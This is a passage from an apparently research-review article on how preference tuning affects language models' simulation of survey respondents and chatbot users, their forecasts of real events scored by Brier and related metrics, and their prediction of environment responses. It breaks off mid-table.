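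Ahnert and colleagues found that the size of this effect varies between surveys. When tuned models predicted votes in the 2025 German election, the percentages they stated had a total variation distance (TVD) about 0.30 lower than their first-token probabilities. For the 2016 US election, the difference was 0.03 and wasn't statistically significant. Token probabilities also depended more on the order and labels of the answer options than stated percentages did.

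Every tuned model stated percentages and no base model did, so the mediation analysis can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of that method. The 6.46 points it attributes to other benefits of tuning therefore include the benefit of stating percentages. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had both kinds of model state percentages, tuning lowered the average TVD only slightly.

Tuned models' tendency to repeat one answer when sampled can't explain the trade-off in *SimBench*, because there they stated percentages. If their predictions are too narrow, those percentages must be too lopsided. Researchers might correct this by moving every percentage part of the way towards an even split, if they have real answers to other questions to work out how far.

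Comparing tuned models with each other avoids the difference in method. *SimBench* reports scores for the training stages of OLMo 2, and every version after the base model used the same method, which was to output percentages.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

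DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the two larger models' scores by 30 and 8.5 points. Preference tuning can therefore improve a model's estimates of human answers, even though it reduced the variety of OLMo 2's own answers in the tests described earlier.

### Predicting individual people

Predicting one person's answer is harder than predicting a group's total. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave three tuned models the demographic details of 100 people from the World Values Survey and asked them to predict each person's answers to 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. The models gave the exact answer about 29% to 42% of the time, which the researchers describe as slightly better than chance.

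One of the people, a man with a middle level of education who was born in the 1970s, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but the model predicted that he would strongly disagree. The researchers then had the models write several opinions that fitted each demographic detail and use them to choose an answer. This made the answers more varied but not reliably more accurate. On half the questions, the opinions all took the same side whatever the person's background. For example, the models always supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places.

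Yu and colleagues attribute these fixed views to RLHF, but they tested no base models. Some errors also have nothing to do with training. Ahnert and colleagues looked for the voters whose 2016 choices were hardest to predict and found a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump and a very conservative Republican in Texas who voted for Clinton. No model could be expected to guess these votes from the descriptions, because a model that did would be wrong about most similar people.

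More information about a person should help. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues that gave a model long interviews with each of 1,000 people, then had it answer questions from the General Social Survey as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as often as they matched their own when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would have matched 68%. A similar study by Toubia and colleagues reached 88% on experiments in behavioural economics. To know how much the interviews contribute, we would also need the score of a simple guess, such as the most common answer among people of the same age, sex and party.

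### Predicting the results of experiments

Most experiments compare groups. For example, researchers show different messages to two random groups and measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between the groups' average answers. A model can describe each group fairly accurately and still miss this difference, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues. If 50% of one group and 55% of the other support a policy, a model that predicts 50% for both has a total variation distance (TVD) of at most 0.05 for each group, but it predicts no effect.

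A model can also get the effect right while getting both groups wrong. If it predicts 70% and 75%, each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, but the 5-point difference is correct. A poor score on *SimBench* therefore doesn't rule out predicting experimental effects well, because an error shared by both groups cancels when we subtract one from the other.

Two large studies compared simulated effects with real ones. Hewitt and colleagues used 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States, and Cui and colleagues used 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.85 for the first collection and 0.5 for the second, and report that models overestimated effect sizes in both. Models can overestimate effects even when the correlation is high, because a model that doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1.

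*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a system built on language models on 276 economics field experiments. The system predicted the outcome correctly in 78% of cases. Its accuracy varied greatly between experiments and was particularly low for those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Models also show effects that people don't. In the study by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated result would be almost useless for predicting whether a study with people would find one. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, so some of the additional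 effects the models showed may be real.

Too little variation could cause both the exaggerated effects and the false positives. Suppose people rate a product on a scale from 1 to 10, and a new advert raises the average by 0.2. With 100 people in each group, the table compares normal variation with the much smaller variation of a narrow simulation.

| | People | Narrow simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0.2 | 0.2 |
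| Standard deviation of the ratings | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Difference divided by its standard error | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Researchers usually call a result significant when the last figure is above about 2. The simulation gets the difference in ratings right, but its effect looks four times as large on the standard scale, and a result that would be unclear with real people becomes significant. Adding more simulated people makes this worse. With 10,000 in each group, even a difference of 0.02 would be significant, though it might reflect only a small quirk in how the model responds to the wording.

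### A shopping survey that models had not seen

A model could predict the results of a published survey, such as Pew's, from memory. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an unpublished survey from 2010. In it, 52 young Koreans considered 12 promotions for three brands of instant noodles and said whether they would buy any on a shopping trip, which brand they would choose and how many packs they would take.

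The researchers gave ten models the same questions along with the respondents' details. As a baseline, they scored a prediction that ignored the promotions and always gave the overall distribution of human answers. This baseline is demanding because it comes from the same 52 people whose answers the models had to predict, so a researcher couldn't use it without running the survey first.

| Measure | Best model | Pooled human answers |
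|---|---|---|
| Error in the share who buy | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Error in the share choosing each brand | 0.055 | 0.180 |
| Error in the average number of packs | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Wasserstein distance for the number of packs | 1.47 | 0.64 |

The models predicted brand choice well. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, closely tracked how choices changed between promotions, with a correlation of 0.957, helped by a prompt that included each person's usual preference for the three brands. But four models predicted that people would buy something under every promotion, and three others tended to predict more purchases under the promotions where people made fewer.

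The number of packs bought was the hardest to predict. No model predicted the average as well as the pooled answers did, and the models did even worse on the spread. Moon and colleagues found that most models' predictions were closer to everyone buying the average number than to the real distribution. They missed much of the variation and the shoppers who buy unusually large amounts.

A model could also predict the average well but the distribution poorly. Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the average (0.73 packs), but its Wasserstein distance was 1.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error in the average was nearly twice as large (1.43 packs), but its Wasserstein distance was lower, at 1.47. The Wasserstein distance is always at least as large as the error in the average. Gemini's two figures are almost equal, so its simulated shoppers mostly erred in one direction, while Qwen's distribution also had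 the wrong shape.

The survey is small, and the promotions changed people's answers only slightly, which makes the pooled prediction unusually hard to beat. No base models were tested, so the study can't show whether tuning caused the narrow distributions. But it adds to the evidence against asking models to reason before they answer as a person. The average correlation with human patterns was 0.76 without reasoning, 0.72 with free reasoning and 0.69 with reasoning structured by the prompt.

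The newer GPT-5.4 has similar problems. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared silicon samples generated quickly with ones generated more slowly, using more computing power. The fast samples were at least as good, but both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

### Simulated users

Developers also use models to simulate chatbot users, so they can test a new assistant without recruiting anyone. They usually tell a tuned model to act as a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argue that tuned models are poorly suited to this because they have learned to write complete, clear and cooperative messages. Real users often make little effort, leave out details and explain what they want over several turns. Simulated users also often keep chatting after the point where a real user would have what they need and leave.

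Naous and colleagues instead trained models to predict the human side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Each training example included a short summary of what the person wanted, so researchers could later give the simulated user a particular task. The summary left out the details, which the model had to supply in its own words. The models also learned to mark when the person would end the conversation.

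The table shows perplexity on people's messages when the models had the summary. The models trained on WildChat, though the WildChat test used different people. PRISM is a separate collection.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.8 | 10.3 |
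| UserLM-8b | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The specially trained UserLM models did much better than the others. But the tuned assistants also predicted people better than their base models did, whereas Kang and colleagues found the opposite. In Kang and colleagues' tests, base Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of only 4.3 on WildChat. The model versions differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain an eleven-fold difference in perplexity between the two studies' base models. The prompt is a more likely cause. A base model may not treat a bare summary and chat markers as the start of a conversation, and Naous and colleagues had chosen the assistants' prompts by how well the assistants predicted WildChat with them.

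Training removed this disadvantage. When Naous and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same training on users' messages, those that started from a base model had lower perplexity than those that started from a tuned one. They suggest that assistants start further from human writing because developers tune them largely on text from other models. The choice of starting model therefore depends on whether a researcher plans to train it or only prompt it.

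UserLM-8b's opening messages were also more varied than GPT-4o's. It scored 94.6% for word variety, close to real users' 94.0%, while GPT-4o scored 74.4%.

An assistant's score can depend on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and math tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, since UserLM-8b predicts real users' messages better, but a confusing or forgetful simulated user would also lower the assistant's score. The best check would be to have real people bring the same tasks to GPT-4o and compare their success rate with the two figures.

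### Do better assistants make worse simulated users?

Naous and colleagues report that better assistants are worse at simulating users. The perplexity table gives some support for this, since the tuned 8B model predicted people's messages less well than the tuned 1B model. But the two models come from different Llama releases, so they differ in tuning as well as size.

The later results from Kang and colleagues support only the related claim that turning a model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The size of the decline varied greatly between models, but Kang and colleagues didn't test whether it was larger for better assistants.

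In surveys, by contrast, models that were better assistants tended to simulate people better. Among eight models, *SimBench* scores correlated at 0.71 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. These models stated percentages, and a knowledgeable assistant may be good at describing what other people think. To play a user, it has to write like someone less clear and less patient than it is. So a researcher can't use a model's survey results to judge how well it will simulate a conversation.

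### How to validate simulated participants

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify conclusions drawn from simulated people. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that a model matches people in one study, then use it in place of people in a related study without collecting human data there. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers in the related study and use them to correct the simulated ones.

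The heuristic approach can't guarantee that the model has no systematic error in the new study. Some of the usual evidence for it is also weak. Researchers have asked people to tell human and simulated answers apart, but people judge one answer at a time and won't notice that a hundred convincing answers are nearly the same. Others have checked whether simulated people behave as economic theory predicts. Models often follow such theories more closely than people do, so a close fit may be a sign of a poor simulation.

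Researchers also make many choices that can change their conclusions. Jamie Cummins examined four of them in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025): the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt, and how the answer scale is presented. According to Ahnert and colleagues, the simulated answers varied widely. If someone tries many combinations and reports the one that best matches a known survey, the match may be luck. To guard against this, researchers can fix their choices before seeing the human answers, or test the chosen combination on questions they didn't use to select it.

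Hullman and colleagues think uncorrected simulations are useful early in research. A simulated trial can reveal instructions that participants might misunderstand, or help a researcher choose the most promising of many designs. The researcher then tests that design on people, so an error in the simulation may waste time but doesn't become a published finding.

To support a conclusion about people, simulated answers need correction. In its simplest form, calibration uses this estimate:

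estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) for the people surveyed

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. The researcher also surveys 200 real people and simulates each of them. Of the real people, 55% support the policy, compared with 64% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation overestimates support in this group by 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%. The correction works even if the model is badly biased, but the 200 people must be a random sample of the population that the 10,000 simulated people represent.

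How much precision the simulation adds depends on the correlation between real and simulated answers, written ρ. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting of the two sources, n real people give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without a simulation. For 200 people, this gives the following:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
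| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 556 |

A model that gives every simulated person the same answer adds nothing, because its answers don't vary with people's real ones. Calibration can remove its bias but can't recover the differences between people that the model left out. Even a better model will often bring only modest gains because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, human behaviour is highly variable.

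*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for studies that will use simulated averages alone. Researchers first calibrate the model on human participants, then use it only if it passes an equivalence test, which checks whether the remaining difference from people is smaller than a limit set in advance. The rule covers averages, percentages and differences between groups, but not the distribution of individual answers or the interpretation of free text. Researchers who need either of those have to compare them with human answers directly.

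## Does preference tuning help or harm forecasts of real events?

Tuned models can forecast real events well, and by mid-2026 the best systems built on them scored about as well as top human forecasters. This doesn't show that preference tuning helped, because no published test seems to compare a base model with its tuned version on the same yes-or-no questions about the news. The closest comparisons suggest that tuning often makes token probabilities and sampled predictions worse but can improve the percentages a model states.

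Narrow outputs need not ruin a forecast, because a forecast needs one stated probability rather than varied samples. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% should give that figure every time.

### The Brier score

Researchers usually score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared error. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25.

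If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecast of 99% has an expected score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Easy questions can also produce a low score. If only 10% of the events in a test happen, a forecaster who always answers 10% will score 0.09 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with this kind of constant forecast on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities.

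### Base and tuned models on the same questions

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models on an uncertain outcome, though not a future one. The models read ten facts about a person from US Census data and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so a good prediction is often far from 0% or 100%. The table shows Brier scores for 160,000 people, first from the token probabilities of two answer options and then from probabilities the models stated as numbers.

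| Model | Token probabilities, base | Token probabilities, tuned | Stated number, base | Stated number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Yi 34B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
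| Gemma 2B | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

With token probabilities, the tuned model did worse in five of the eight pairs. With stated numbers, it did better in five, mostly by small margins, and worse in two.

The base models' token probabilities clustered around 50%, while the tuned models' were often near 0% or 100%. Base Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and its tuned version was overconfident by 22. The two versions were equally good at ranking people by how likely they were to earn more than $50,000, with an AUROC of 0.86. But the tuned model's Brier score was 0.27, worse than the 0.23 it would have received for always answering 37%, which is about the share of people who earned that much.

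Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ran a test closer to forecasting. They generated 100 artificial epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public health intervention brings them down. They gave base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 the first 60 numbers of each epidemic, without labels or instructions, and had each model continue the series ten times. They scored the predictions with CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for whether cases will exceed each possible threshold, such as 100 or 200.

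At 210 steps ahead, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model had at least ten times the error of its base model in 41% of the epidemics, and the tuned 405-billion-parameter model did in 63%. This never happened at 16 steps ahead, or at 210 steps in a control set of series that grew in a straight line. The tuned models may have continued the exponential growth more consistently, while some of the base models' continuations levelled off or fell.

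An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), similarly found that Llama 2's chat versions typically forecast series of numbers worse than their base models.

These tests don't settle what tuning does to forecasts of news events. Merrill and colleagues compared sampled continuations, a kind of task on which tuned models usually do badly. They had to do this because base models don't reliably follow instructions to state a forecast. Their comparison also combines the effects of all post-training stages.

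But their wider results suggest that yes-or-no questions can miss a serious weakness in forecasting quantities. When about 28 tuned models forecast a strategy game, the more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but worse CRPS on long-range forecasts of quantities in the same games. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

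### What a forecasting system adds

The best AI forecasters are systems that run one or more language models through several steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one built by Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves current information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

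Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast by a system from another company, FutureSearch. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, asked it how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of a model with their own research tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, citing the large number of cold viruses and the difficulty of persuading people to use a preventive spray.

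Some systems also recalibrate their forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* uses Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecast's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

Developers choose a and b to fit past questions with known outcomes. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 95% becomes 81% and a forecast of 99% becomes 91%. The same adjustment can worsen extreme forecasts that were already well calibrated, so the system uses a different b for each source of questions.

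Recalibration can repair much of the overconfidence that tuning causes, as long as the model is overconfident in a consistent way. In the Census test, recalibration could have made good use of the tuned Llama model's ranking. Averaging several forecasts reduces random errors, but if every model is overconfident in the same direction, the average will be too. Retrieval can hide poor calibration, because the system can copy a market price or an expert's estimate if it finds one. A good score for the whole system is therefore weak evidence that the model inside it is well calibrated.

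Developers can also avoid relying on a single stated percentage. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) calculated forecasts from GPT-4o's token probabilities and reached a Brier score of 0.186, 19% better than the score from simply asking the model. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a calibrator that represents each forecast as a range of possible probabilities and reports the average.

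### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning can improve forecasts if developers reward accurate probabilities instead of answers that people like. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model this way. The model read a Polymarket question with news headlines from before a chosen date, then reasoned and stated a probability. Once the outcome was known, the reward was the negative Brier score of that forecast.

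The model saw the questions in chronological order, and saw each one only once because repeating them would have let it memorise the outcomes. The best version trained on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 generated ones, and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
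| Model after this training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The starting model had already been post-trained, so the table shows the effect of a different reward, not of tuning a base model. Part of the gain came from combining forecasts and training on more questions. A single forecast from a model trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199.

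Even a well-chosen reward can fail if the training algorithm distorts it. Standard GRPO samples several forecasts for a question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. With two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close they are. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model produces forecasts of 90% and 95%. If the event happens, the 95% forecast scores better and gets +1, while the correct 90% forecast gets −1.

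| Advantage of 95% over 90% | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | +0.0075 | −0.0925 | −0.0025 |
| After GRPO's division | +2 | −2 | +1.6 |

The Brier reward correctly favours 90%, because the rare miss is penalised much more at 95%. After standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a miss is penalised no more than a hit is rewarded, so training pushes the model towards 95% and beyond. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts from standard GRPO were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were, although the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The best version used ReMax, which compares each reward with a baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

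Preference tuning can improve forecasts if real outcomes replace human preferences. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had a model write pairs of forecasts, then used DPO to favour the one closer to what happened. This lowered the Brier score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 0.221 to 0.200. A control model trained with random outcomes reached 0.214, so about a third of the gain did not come from learning real outcomes. Ranking forecasts by closeness ignores how much worse the losing forecast was, a flaw it shares with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. That might explain why another model in the study improved on average but made slightly more very bad forecasts, with Brier scores above 0.5 on 8.5% of questions instead of 7.5%.

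Later work has varied the reward and the source of questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) rewards the log score (negative log loss) and reports that its trained model achieved better Brier scores than larger models without this training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on live questions as they resolve and reports improvement over eight days. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses questions that need a name or other short answer. The Brier score gives a very unsure model little reason to look for the right answer, so the researchers added a reward for being correct, which improved accuracy on their validation questions without worsening the Brier score.

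Outcomes are also a noisy measure of the reasoning behind a forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can earn a higher reward than a well-supported forecast. Some developers therefore also score the research process against a list of criteria.

In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a trained open model scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). On the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, always answering 50% would score 0.25 and beat both. The training did lower the open model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raise the share of questions it answered from 79% to almost 100%.

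We also don't know whether this training works better than recalibrating the finished model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for comparing the two methods with the same model, data and computing power.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) tested 14 tuned models without access to news. Most had Brier scores of about 0.25 or worse; lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, while the average human crowd forecast scored 0.149.

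The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from questions on prediction platforms and half from questions generated from data such as share prices. In an earlier update from the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had the best AI score at 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

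In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best AI entry, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the prediction-platform questions, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the training study by Turtel and colleagues, reports that superforecasters still led a leaderboard from around July with 69.3, and that its own Foresight-v3 was fourth with 67.7.

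The platform Metaculus runs live forecasting tournaments. In February 2026, it said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

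The ForecastBench comparison is also uncertain. The superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024, so the institute must estimate their scores on newer questions. It plans a new round with them in fall 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that when developers enter many systems every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by chance. This statistical point is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

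Some AI systems may also score well because they draw on human forecasts. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, argues that the Brier score rewards a model for repeating a public market price. The preprint found that leading models added almost no information beyond that price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added much more in the one round with published human forecasts.

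### Leaked answers

Many studies test models on past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, but this can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 test. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if she had died. At least 3.8% of the questions in the 2024 study of 14 models had a similar flaw.

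Searches limited to old pages can leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Websites also update pages without changing the date.

Leakage of outcomes into training data could bias a comparison between base and tuned models. Developers may collect preference data after pretraining ends, so a tuned model's training data can cover slightly later events than its base model's. Leakage also makes overconfidence look like skill, because a forecast of 99% scores almost perfectly when the outcome was in the training data. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid these problems by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet.

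### Hedging and gambling

Hedging towards 50% can make an uninformed model look better than an informed but overconfident one. A model that says 99% and is right 70% of the time scores worse than one that always says 50%, although the overconfident model's answers are far more useful. In the Census test, base Gemma 2B scored 0.25 from its token probabilities and its tuned version scored a worse 0.63, but the tuned version ranked people better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.62.

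Forecasting tournaments can reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tournament in which many questions depend on one evenly balanced election. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain will do very well half the time and very badly otherwise. A well-calibrated forecaster will do better on average but is less likely to come first, so winning one tournament is weak evidence of good calibration.

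To test preference tuning fairly, researchers would save copies of a model before and after preference tuning. They would then give the base model and its tuned versions the same news articles and ask them to forecast events that haven't happened yet, using example forecasts to show the base model how to state a probability. They would compare the scores before and after recalibrating each version on a separate set of questions. If the tuned model did worse only before recalibration, tuning would have made it overconfident without reducing what it could predict.

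## Can tuned models predict how an environment responds to an action?

Large tuned models predict the results of simple actions fairly well, but a small model can beat them after training on recorded actions and their results. We can't tell how much of the tuned models' error comes from tuning, because the main studies don't compare a base model with its tuned version on this task.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses the term "text world model" for a model that predicts an environment's next state in text. That state might be a web page, a command's output, a software tool's response or a message from a user.

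### How small errors add up

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes an episode from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The player opens a microwave, and the game displays a message that the microwave is open and has an egg in it. A model can easily predict that the door will open, but it can't infer that there is an egg inside unless an earlier description mentioned it.

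Suppose a model simulating the game predicts an empty microwave. The player can still heat the apple, so nothing goes wrong at first. But if the player later needs an egg, the model has to invent the contents of every cupboard the player searches. If it puts an egg in a drawer that has none in the real game, any plan that depends on that egg will fail there.

If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, a sequence of 30 has a 74% chance of having no errors. At 95%, that chance falls to 21%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice one error can cause others. Many errors also don't affect the task.

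### Prompted and fine-tuned predictors

In *From Word to World* (ICLR 2026), Li and colleagues evaluate predictors at three levels. They measure accuracy over one step and over long sequences, how performance changes with more data, larger models and unfamiliar settings, and whether the predictions help agents (programs that choose actions) complete tasks.

They prompted seven tuned models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with three examples and with none. They also fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on recorded interactions. For most environments, they had GPT-4o choose the actions and collected 40,000 to 70,000 sequences. The table shows how often a prediction exactly matched the environment's real response.

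| Environment | Best tuned model, no examples | Best tuned model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shop) | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

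Exact matching especially penalizes prompted models. Adding three examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%, probably in large part because they showed it the expected format. On StableToolBench, the best prompted model scored 14% and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 79% under a more lenient measure based on shared words.

These results don't show that base models predict better than tuned ones. The base models had been fine-tuned on thousands of examples from each environment, and Li and colleagues didn't give any tuned model the same training.

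To test longer sequences, they had an agent complete tasks inside the simulation, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it worked only in the real environment. With the Qwen predictor, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. GPT-4o completed 29% of WebShop tasks when it worked in the real shop, but only 17% when its actions from the simulation were replayed there. The Qwen predictor couldn't predict which products a search would return. When the simulation began with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

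The ratio compares total success rates, so a model could score well even if the agent succeeded at different tasks in the two settings. The ratio also depends on the agent. Weaker agents took actions unlike those in the training data, and the predictions became less reliable. In SciWorld, training the model on interactions from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

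More data helped most in the open-ended environments. Accuracy in the three rule-governed games levelled off at about 20,000 sequences, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones. Accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 sequences, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000.

The predictions also helped agents avoid mistakes they couldn't undo. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. More checks didn't always help, since GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with two checks but only to 25.6% with 50.

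### Training a predictor

The usual way to train a predictor is SFT on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, developers train the model to write out either the whole next state or only what changed. Writing out the whole state suits games whose states can be described briefly. A web page can take thousands of tokens to describe, but a click may change only a few items, so predicting only the changes is more efficient.

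Reinforcement learning can reward accurate predictions directly. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding accurate predictions of the next state, the game's reward and whether the task was complete. They tested it on 2,954 transitions from text games.

| Model | State unchanged | State changed | All transitions |
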